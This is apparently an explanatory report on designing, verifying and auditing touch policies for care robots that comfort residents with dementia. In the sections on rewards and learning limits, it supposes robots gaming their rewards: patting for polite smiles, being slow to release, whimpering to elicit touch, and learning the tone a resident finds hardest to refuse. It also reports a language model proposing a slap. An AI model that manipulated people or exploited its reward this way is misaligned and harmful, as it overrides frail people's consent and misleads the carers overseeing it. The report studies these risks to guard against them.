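Responses rated below 5 count as zero. If the only two possible responses were rated 8 and 7, they would get 27 and 8 points, so the robot would choose the first 77% of the time. Volunteers liked squeezes best no matter what they had just done themselves, so a robot that always chose the highest-rated response would only squeeze. Volunteers also said they liked variety.

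If a person holds on for 1.5 seconds without doing anything else, the robot squeezes 57% of the time, rubs 22%, pats 10%, and otherwise keeps still. Block and colleagues were surprised that volunteers enjoyed this, because they knew the Georgia Tech students had disliked a robot's comforting stroke. They think the difference is that their own volunteers had chosen to enter the hug. If so, a robot can learn from the volunteers' ratings what to do during a hug, but not when to start one.

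The same design could go badly wrong with someone who did not want the hug. The classifier has no category for fear or struggling. It would probably classify a woman who froze as holding on, and the robot would then most likely squeeze her. When one volunteer shifted their body, the robot detected a rub, and it responds to rubs with a squeeze 55% of the time. A person can normally make it let go by leaning back, but has to push twice as hard while it is gesturing. If a squeeze has a fixed length, the software can't respond to the person at all until it ends.

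In live hugs with 16 new volunteers, the classifier was 86% accurate. But people paused between gestures, so the researchers counted "hold" as correct throughout. A classifier that always output "hold" would have scored 100%, so the 86% figure doesn't show how many gestures the robot missed.

### When to grip and when to let go

Most hugging robots have fixed timing. *Learning and Blending Robot Hugging Behaviors in Time and Space* (2022) says that even robots that sense when to start and end a hug mostly ignore the person in between, and proposes learning the timing and motion from people. HuggieBot 3.0 takes a little of its timing from the person, because when it returns a squeeze, it holds the squeeze for as long as the person does.

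*Modeling the Timing and Duration of Grip Behavior to Express Emotions for a Social Robot* (Zheng, Shiomi and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of when and for how long a robot should grip a person's hand while they watch heart-warming or frightening videos together. Nobody can mark the peak of Ruth's crying in advance, as a programmer can mark the climax of a video. The model also covers only when a grip best expresses a feeling, not whether the person wants her hand gripped.

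A care robot would benefit more from learning how long each resident takes to respond. If Maria usually takes its hand within four seconds and Ruth needs 25, the robot can wait longer for Ruth. It could also learn how long each of them tends to hold on, and relax its fingers a little before they usually let go.

### Learning one person's preferences

The simplest way for the robot to learn what Ruth likes is to count how often she accepts its offers. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 60%, as if she had taken its hand in three of five earlier offers. If she ignores the next five, the estimate falls to 3 out of 10, or 30%. This is below the one-third threshold for making an offer in the earlier example, so the robot stops offering.

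A robot that has stopped offering someone touch has no way of finding out that she has changed her mind. Engineers usually solve this problem through exploration, which means having a machine occasionally try an option that looks worse. It is acceptable for the robot to explore by holding out its hand, particularly if a carer decides when to try again, but not by stroking her, because it would be touching someone it predicts doesn't want to be touched, as an experiment.

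Even people who answer clearly may answer differently later. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in various situations at home, and repeated one question for each person. Of the 99 whose answers they could compare, 56 made a different first choice the second time. Some of them probably answered carelessly, but a robot that took one accepted touch as a lasting preference would often be wrong.

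A robot could also start from what it knows about someone's personality. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people filled in a 78-item questionnaire and chose their preferred robot actions in 1,800 scenes. Giving one model their profiles raised its score for predicting the choices from 65.6 to 74.8 out of 100. The real gain would be smaller, because the researchers reported whichever version of the profile worked best for each person. The researchers also considered all the available actions socially reasonable, so the test measured which acceptable actions people preferred, not whether an action was acceptable at all. Few people with dementia could complete such a questionnaire.

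### Robots steered by language models

Developers increasingly use large AI models to control robots. A vision-language model can analyse a scene and select from a list of actions, such as speaking, holding out a hand or calling a carer. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested this approach on real encounters in a café. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The vision-language model suits touch better, because a separate program can check the selected action against the touch policy before the arm moves.

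Several tests from 2026 measure how well such models judge what is socially appropriate. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses still images, and *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses short videos. Che, Lian and colleagues found that people judged a robot's actions better from a video than from a single frame. They also tested 48 models on whether each proposed action was appropriate. The best, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 out of 100 for agreement with human judges, while people averaged 86.9.

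The scenes in the video test include signs of refusal and physical contact without prior consent, but Che and colleagues give no separate score for touch. Eight Chinese students judged the actions, and the researchers discarded any action on which the students disagreed too much. This may have removed harder questions, such as whether to stroke a crying stranger. Newer models would probably score higher, but only on the easier cases that remained.

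Xu and colleagues kept the disagreements between people's answers. They had GPT-5.6-sol answer as 16 different personalities and took a vote, which matched a person's first choice 41% of the time. The vote picked an action that person had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for random choices. Much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement between people, since even the most popular human answer to each question matched only 49% of first choices. Staying quietly nearby was also a more common answer from the models than from people, which is a fairly safe mistake. The 18 possible actions included comforting someone but did not distinguish a kind word from a hand on the arm.

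Ren and Belpaeme's study, in which language models described touches, is the most direct test of judgement about touch. People reading the descriptions were supposed to call a touch appropriate if it would suit any situation, yet they judged 29% of the robot's touches inappropriate when the culture matched. One model proposed expressing anger with a swift slap to the back of the hand. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the researchers had deliberately set few moral limits. Nobody has shown that current models do better when a physical robot arm touches a person.

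### Rewarding smiles and time together

Many robots learn by trial and error to increase a number called a reward. Smiles are a convenient basis for the reward because a camera can count them. Suppose Ruth smiles seven times out of ten when the robot pats her and four times out of ten when it holds out its hand. A robot that earns a point for each smile will learn to pat her every time, even if she smiles out of politeness or embarrassment. Most of the German students whom Nao patted also smiled or laughed, and nobody could tell exactly why.

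Rewarding the robot for time spent together is worse, because a hug lasts longer if the robot is slow to notice that the person is leaning back. Training could then make it slower to let go, even if no one intended that. Rewarding it only when a resident reaches out by herself would be safer, but the robot might learn to whimper until she picked up its hand, much as HIRO's crying gets people to rock it.

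### Residents who cannot protest

> Two women on the same corridor hate being stroked. One slaps the robot's hand away. The other can barely move or speak.

If a robot learns from protests, it will soon stop stroking a woman who objects, but it will keep stroking a woman who has never objected every evening, whether or not she welcomes it.

The same error distorts the figures for a whole home. If 40 out of 100 residents dislike a robot's stroking but only 10 of them can show it, the data will put unwelcome strokes at 10% instead of 40%. The more disabled the residents are, the better the robot will seem to be doing. Xu and colleagues avoided a similar mistake in their questionnaire by counting unmarked actions as neither accepted nor rejected. Developers should treat a resident's silence the same way in a robot's training data.

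### Faces that the software misreads

Sumioka and colleagues warned that developers train facial expression software mostly on younger adults posing for a camera. This may make the software less accurate for people with dementia. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (2019), Asgarian and colleagues tested seven programs that locate points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which is often the first step in reading an expression. The programs did worse on older people with dementia than on those without it, even after retraining.

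Such errors can lead to too much touch or too little. A man whose mouth turns down at rest may look sad to the software, so the robot offers him comfort whenever it passes. A woman whose face hardly moves may look calm when she is terrified, so the robot doesn't comfort her. Training the software on more photographs of older faces would help the man, but it may not help the woman, because her face may show nothing a camera can detect.

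### Making the robot more cautious

Designers can penalize the robot more for missing a refusal than for missing a chance to comfort someone. If, as before, an unwelcome touch does nine times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the robot should let go once the probability that Ruth wants the touch to end exceeds 0.1.

The same ratio can also change which model is best. The table compares three models using their results on the synthetic videos in the test by Che and colleagues. Each model gets 9 penalty points for every improper action it approved and 1 for every proper action it rejected, assuming that 60 of every 100 proposed actions are proper.

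| Model | Improper actions it approved | Proper actions it rejected | Cost per 100 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 14.8% | 26.0% | 69 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.5% | 37.4% | 53 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 82.3% | 0.7% | 297 |

GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest overall score, but Kimi-K2.6 would be the better choice for touch because it approved fewer improper actions. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B approved nearly everything and was still right about 65% of the time, so a developer looking only at accuracy could badly underestimate the danger.

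Penalizing a robot for ignoring refusals can't help with refusals that are missing from its training data. If a resident can barely move, someone who knows her has to supply the labels, for instance by watching recordings of her care and marking when she seems unwilling. A daughter may know that her mother holds her breath when she is frightened. But relatives and carers also misread people, and filming intimate care invades a resident's privacy. Researchers often settle disagreements between labelers by majority vote, which would be a mistake here. If one nurse who knows the resident well sees fear and three strangers don't, the label should be "possible dissent".

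Designers can also limit what the robot learns. It could adjust its voice, how long it waits and which hand it holds out, while people decide whether it may initiate touch, where, and how easily it lets go. Block and colleagues noticed that volunteers sometimes ended a hug by accident when they shifted their grip, and suggested that their robot ignore such brief drops in pressure. That might improve hugs for volunteers, but a care robot should let go even though some releases will be accidental, because a frail person's attempt to get free may be just as brief. Within these limits, the robot could still learn which tone of voice Ruth finds hardest to refuse.

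When the robot is unsure whether someone wants contact, it can offer a hand instead. This works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty, and a classifier trained on students may give a wrong answer with high confidence when the person is a woman of 90. If the robot is already touching someone when it becomes unsure, it should let go before offering its hand. It should also count its offers, because a robot that is always unsure about a particular person would otherwise hold out its hand to them all evening.

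## Testing and verifying a touch policy

Before a care home lets a robot touch residents, the robot's makers need evidence that the contact won't injure anyone, that the robot follows its touch policy (for example, by letting go when it is unsure), and that residents welcome the touch. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. A robot could stroke a resident's arm with safe force and within its rules even though she hates it.

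### Force, pressure and speed

Engineers limit both the force of a robot's contact and its pressure, which is force divided by area. A push of 20 newtons from a padded palm of 20 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre. The same push from the edge of a finger, over half a square centimetre, exerts 40 newtons per square centimetre.

The most widely used limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification by the International Organization for Standardization for industrial robots that work beside people. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the numbers came from researchers in Mainz, who measured how hard they could press on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults before it began to hurt. The specification allows at least twice as much for impacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief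 loads better. For example, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied a limit of 280 newtons for the first half second of a collision and 140 newtons after that.

By the time a robot measures the force of a collision, it has already hit someone, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the person's soft tissue, with stiffness *k*. If *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the robot's arm and *m*ₕ that of the body part, the combined mass that matters is:

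*μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

At speed *v*, the impact puts energy ½*μv*² into the tissue. A spring pressed with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

With illustrative values of 4 kilograms for the robot's arm, 2 kilograms for the person's forearm, 40,000 newtons per metre for the forearm's stiffness and 280 newtons for the force limit, the robot may move at up to 1.2 metres a second. If an old woman's forearm could take only half that force and, with less padding, was twice as stiff, the speed limit would fall to 0.43 metres a second.

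Nobody knows the right contact limits for frail people. The German institute IFA developed the early limits for workplaces with collaborative robots, as its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains, and the volunteers tested in Mainz were healthy. In a healthy adult, pain usually starts well before injury. Fragile skin may tear before it hurts, often because something drags it sideways, and a limit on pressing force doesn't cover that. Repeating the Mainz experiment on people who can't say when it hurts would be hard to justify. ISO has begun a new project on contact thresholds, which DIN's *Collaborative Safety* dates to June 2025, but it may not establish limits for frail people.

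A caress will nearly always pass these tests. The robot at Georgia Tech pressed with about 2.5 newtons, less than 2% of the 140-newton limit. The limits matter more for accidents, such as Ruth leaning forward while the arm swings round. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* distinguishes collisions from contact the person wants, and would keep the load tolerable in both. Affectionate touch needs a stricter standard than "tolerable", because a caress should not come close to hurting.

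### Standards and product law

ISO also has a standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482. ISO 13482 (2014) acknowledges that no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed when it was published. A companion ISO document describes the tests, including those for surface temperature, collision injury and control of force during intended and unintended contact.

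The revised standard will cover service robots in homes and businesses and will base its safety requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval. It excludes medical applications, so a company that sells its robot as a treatment for agitation may have to follow medical device rules instead.

ISO's draft revision is linked to the EU's new Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally recognises the finished standard, manufacturers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. That could include fright at an unexpected touch, but the regulation doesn't specify how to measure stress or how to test whether the person wanted to be touched.

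A care home also can't assume that a robot is safe for every task. Zanella and colleagues point out that, under the 2025 revision of the industrial standard, engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. The same reasoning applies in a lounge, where an arm that is safe when it holds out a padded hand may not be safe when it carries hot tea past the same chair.

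### Searching for conflicts between rules

To check that a robot obeys its policy, engineers can use *model checking*. They write a simplified model of the robot as a set of states, such as "holding her hand" or "arm lowered", and the events that move the robot between them. A program then checks every state the model can reach for rule violations. Ordinary testing covers only the sequences of events that somebody thought of or happened to generate.

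Calinescu and colleagues describe a conflict between two rules for ALMI, the home-care robot. One requires it to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The other forbids it to call until four minutes after a fall if the person doesn't agree to be helped. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but may not call until four minutes after it. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute.

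*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a patient's consent changes while a system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new consent forbids the tracking, but another rule requires the system to keep monitoring, so the controller gets stuck.

The rules for Ruth's lounge have a similar flaw. Suppose the robot is holding her hand while she cries, and a nurse changes her record to rule out touch. The Comfort rule now requires the robot to keep both hands down, while the Hold rule, which doesn't mention the record, requires it to keep the touch light and still. The Hold rule needs another exception, before the one for dissent, that ends the touch when the record changes.

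### Letting go within three seconds

A robot's program may not follow its touch rules, even if the rules are consistent. The most important thing to check is that the robot ends contact soon after any sign of dissent, say within three seconds.

Suppose the robot ends a touch slowly when Ruth falls asleep, and its programmers wrote the slow release as a single eight-second movement. A model checker could find this sequence:

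1. The robot is holding Ruth's hand.
2. She falls asleep, and the slow release begins.
3. Two seconds later she wakes and pulls away.
4. The robot finishes the slow release, so contact lasts another six seconds.

Calinescu and colleagues found the same kind of error in a proposed design for ALMI, in which the robot would finish fetching ingredients before responding to a fall. To fix the error, Ruth's robot should let dissent interrupt every movement, including a release that has already started.

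The designers can then add up the delays. The sensor might need one second of signal to judge whether she is pulling away, the rule software 0.1 seconds to run, and the fingers 0.5 seconds to open. The robot would then let go after 1.6 seconds, or after 2.6 seconds if the sensor missed the first sign and caught the next a second later. The model checker would now find no violation.

The verification proves only that contact ends within three seconds if the sensor registers dissent in time. The model assumes the sensor is correct. If a person stiffens and the sensor registers nothing, the robot can keep holding their hand without breaking any rule in the model.

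*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) shows how to model failures that a robot doesn't detect. Its model of a dressing robot has ten states, including one for a snagged garment that the robot hasn't detected. An undetected snag carries a penalty of 10, twice the penalty for abandoning the task. A touch model could likewise include a state for dissent that the robot has missed.

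Suppose the sensor catches 90% of the signs of dissent it can recognise, and misses are independent. With two chances to catch each sign, it catches 99%. But if one in five residents shows dissent only by freezing, which the sensor can't recognise, the robot lets go in time in only 79% of cases, even if its fingers open faster.

The robot needs only a working clock to keep to the ten-minute limit on holding hands, so the limit works even when the robot fails to detect dissent. But a resident could be frightened for up to ten minutes before the robot lets go. If the sensor can't recognise a resident's dissent, a carer should hold her hand instead.

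*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports that most formal verification in robotics up to then had examined the robot and its internal structure, not the person beside it.

### Monitors that run with the robot

A *runtime monitor* checks events while the robot is working, and some can also intervene. De Sanctis and colleagues tested software that enforces their nine rules for a rehabilitation robot. It chose the right action in all 750 test cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. But the tests gave the software the facts directly, instead of having it interpret camera or microphone data, which could introduce errors. They show that the software applies the rules correctly when its information is correct. The prototype on a real humanoid didn't yet implement time limits, which a rule about letting go needs.

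The dressing robot's monitor estimates risk while the robot works, giving recent events more weight. Rafiq and colleagues give the example of a robot that becomes more yielding or stops once the risk of a problem escalating passes 0.5. It also slows down when the person reports pain, and abandons the task if necessary. A comforting robot should stop at a much lower risk, about 0.1, which was the threshold for letting go in the earlier example.

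A monitor would catch a robot that registered a person's dissent but took six seconds to let go. If no sensor registered the dissent, the robot's log could show ten minutes of hand-holding with no violations, even though the person was terrified.

### What 44 studies measured

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to find out whether people welcome a robot's touch. *Charting User Experience in Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Seifi, Bhatia and Hornbæk, 2024) reviewed 44 studies published between 2010 and 2021. Of these, 38 used questionnaires, four used interviews and three measured bodily signals such as skin conductance.

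The robot initiated the touch in only ten of the review's studies, and in five of those the participants only watched a video of it touching someone else. In 21 studies, researchers didn't report how long the contact lasted, and only one study examined unintended contact. Only one study ran over several sessions, so the review offers almost no evidence about whether people tire of a robot's touch or get used to it.

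Sixteen studies examined safety or fear, and 15 examined comfort, enjoyment or engagement. Only one examined autonomy, meaning a sense of control or independence, and it concerned a walking aid. This gap matters most for a touch policy because someone can feel safe and fairly comfortable without knowing how to make the robot stop.

Seifi and colleagues searched two robotics journals and one conference up to October 2021, so they may have missed work in nursing journals. Their figures still give a care home reason to be cautious when a supplier says that "studies show" people like its robot. The home should ask whether a robot in those studies actually touched anyone, for how long, and whether people could refuse.

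### Judging distress without a questionnaire

A questionnaire requires someone to remember the touch, understand the question and rate her feelings on a scale. Ruth may be able to answer if a carer asks straight away whether she liked the touch. A person with severe dementia often can't, and Sumioka and colleagues note that carers may get an irrelevant answer or none. If a carer filled in the form for her, it would record the carer's opinion.

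Software doesn't solve this problem either. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) describes a program that estimates people's experience from their social signals. Its data came from questionnaires filled in by 22 people with an average age of 21. If a woman's dementia is too severe for her to answer a questionnaire, nobody can check the program's estimates against her own answers.

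Trained observers are the best substitute. They can watch a resident for half a minute before the touch, during it and for a few minutes afterwards, and record signs of pleasure, fear, anger or pain. They must watch beforehand because Ruth was already crying. The trial also needs randomly chosen evenings when the same robot speaks to her in the same way but doesn't touch her. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the touch upset her or she was going to get worse anyway.

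Observers who know that the robot is supposed to be comforting may see comfort that isn't there. Researchers can reduce this bias by cropping the robot out of the video, though a moving sleeve may still reveal it. They should also have two people rate each clip separately, and report more than how often the raters agree. If each rater marked a random 5% of clips as showing distress, they would still agree on about 90% of clips by chance.

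At least one observer should know the resident well and, as when labelling training data, the others shouldn't outvote that person.

### Trials in stages

Researchers should start where mistakes do least harm and decide beforehand what would stop the trial. A reasonable order would be:

1. **A dummy arm with sensors.** The robot touches it thousands of times, including with a failed motor or a crashed program.
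2. **Healthy volunteers who act out refusal.** They stiffen, pull away or say "stop" at moments the robot can't predict, so researchers can measure how often and how quickly it lets go.
3. **Older people who can consent and describe what they felt.** Some should have weak arms, tremors or slow speech.
4. **Residents with dementia, with a carer beside them.** The robot only offers its hand, and the carer can stop it at once.
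5. **The same residents, with the carer further away.** This comes closer to an ordinary evening, when the carers are in other rooms.

Virtual reality may be useful for early tests with volunteers. *XR³* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a hidden operator controls a virtual robot while people see it in a headset and experience its touch. Researchers can vary the robot's eye movements and facial expressions while keeping participants safe. This would be a poor way to test touch with residents who have dementia, since the headset might frighten them.

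Tests with acted refusals can reveal that a robot misses obvious dissent. But a robot that passes them may still miss real refusals, because a student told to stiffen probably does so more clearly than a frightened 90-year-old woman.

### How many touches a trial needs

Suppose the robot touches people *n* times and none of the touches is unwelcome. If the true rate of unwelcome touch is *p*, and the touches are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05. For small rates, that gives:

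*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 30 touches is unwelcome, the true rate of unwelcome touches could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 is unwelcome, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 touches with none unwelcome, or about 4,700 with only one.

Even a rate of 1 unwelcome touch in 1,000 is not negligible. In a home where a robot touched 70 residents three times a day, it would mean an unwelcome touch about every five days.

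Repeated touches of the same resident count for less, because someone who likes the robot's hand on Monday will probably like it on Tuesday. If each resident is touched *m* times, statisticians commonly divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike one person's reactions are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.1, a clean run of 3,000 touches gives:

| Residents | Touches each | Equivalent independent touches | Highest rate still plausible |
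| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,580 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 100 | 275 | 1.1% |

If each resident always reacted the same way, 3,000 touches of 30 people would provide only as much information as 30 independent touches, and a 10% rate of bad reactions would remain plausible. Researchers can't estimate *ρ* from a trial with no bad reactions, so they have to assume a value and should choose it cautiously.

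Missed distress also weakens the result. If observers recognise only half of the unwelcome touches, the trial needs 6,000 touches with none recorded as unwelcome, instead of 3,000. The trial must also include people like those the robot will meet, such as residents who are crying in the evening.

A company could get a clean run, with no unwelcome touches, by repeating a trial until the robot passes. A robot that makes an average of one unwelcome touch in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 touches without one. If the company made a trivial change after each failure and started again, the robot would have a 64% chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts. Companies should therefore register each trial beforehand and publish the failures.

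These numbers are a reason to prefer policies that only offer touch. An unwanted offer does less harm than an unwanted caress, so a home might accept one unwanted offer in 100. Testing whether a robot meets that limit would take about 300 independent offers. Researchers would still have to count the residents who took the robot's hand without wanting to.

### After the robot moves in

Few companies will run a trial with thousands of residents before selling a robot, so much of the evidence will have to come from ordinary use. For each touch or offer of touch, the robot should log the time, who started the contact, which rule applied, any dissent it detected, and how long the robot took to let go. It should also record which versions of the software and the resident's preference record were in use.

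Staff should treat complaints as urgent, but they shouldn't take silence for approval, and neither should developers when they interpret training data. Staff can look for other signs of discomfort, such as a woman no longer coming to the lounge since the robot arrived.

Carers should also audit touches chosen at random, because reviewing only those the robot flagged would leave out any objections it missed. If a carer who knows the residents reviews 60 clips a month and finds no unwelcome touch, the home can rule out a rate above about 5%, provided the clips are independent and the carer recognises distress. After a year of clean audits, that upper limit would fall to about 0.4%.

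Auditing requires video, but residents have good reasons not to want a camera on them when they are crying. The robot could save short clips of a few randomly chosen touches, store them in the home and delete them after the audit unless someone has raised a concern. If a resident doesn't agree to filming, a carer can watch some of the touches in person instead. A company needs separate permission to use the clips to train its software.

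Software updates can invalidate earlier results. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their system so that people can replace its rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of the software. This makes mistakes quick to correct, but it also means that someone could take only a few minutes to put the exception for distress after the one for refusal. The robot should not load new rules until they have passed the model checker.

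If an update changes how the robot senses or moves, its makers should replay recorded examples of dissent and repeat the tests with volunteers before it touches residents again. Three thousand touches without a failure under the old software don't establish a failure rate for the new software. The Machinery Regulation will help investigators because it requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

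A care home should decide in advance when it will switch off affectionate touch. One injury, or one failure to let go after clear dissent, should be enough to switch it off on every robot with the same software until somebody has found the cause. The robots can still talk to residents and call carers.
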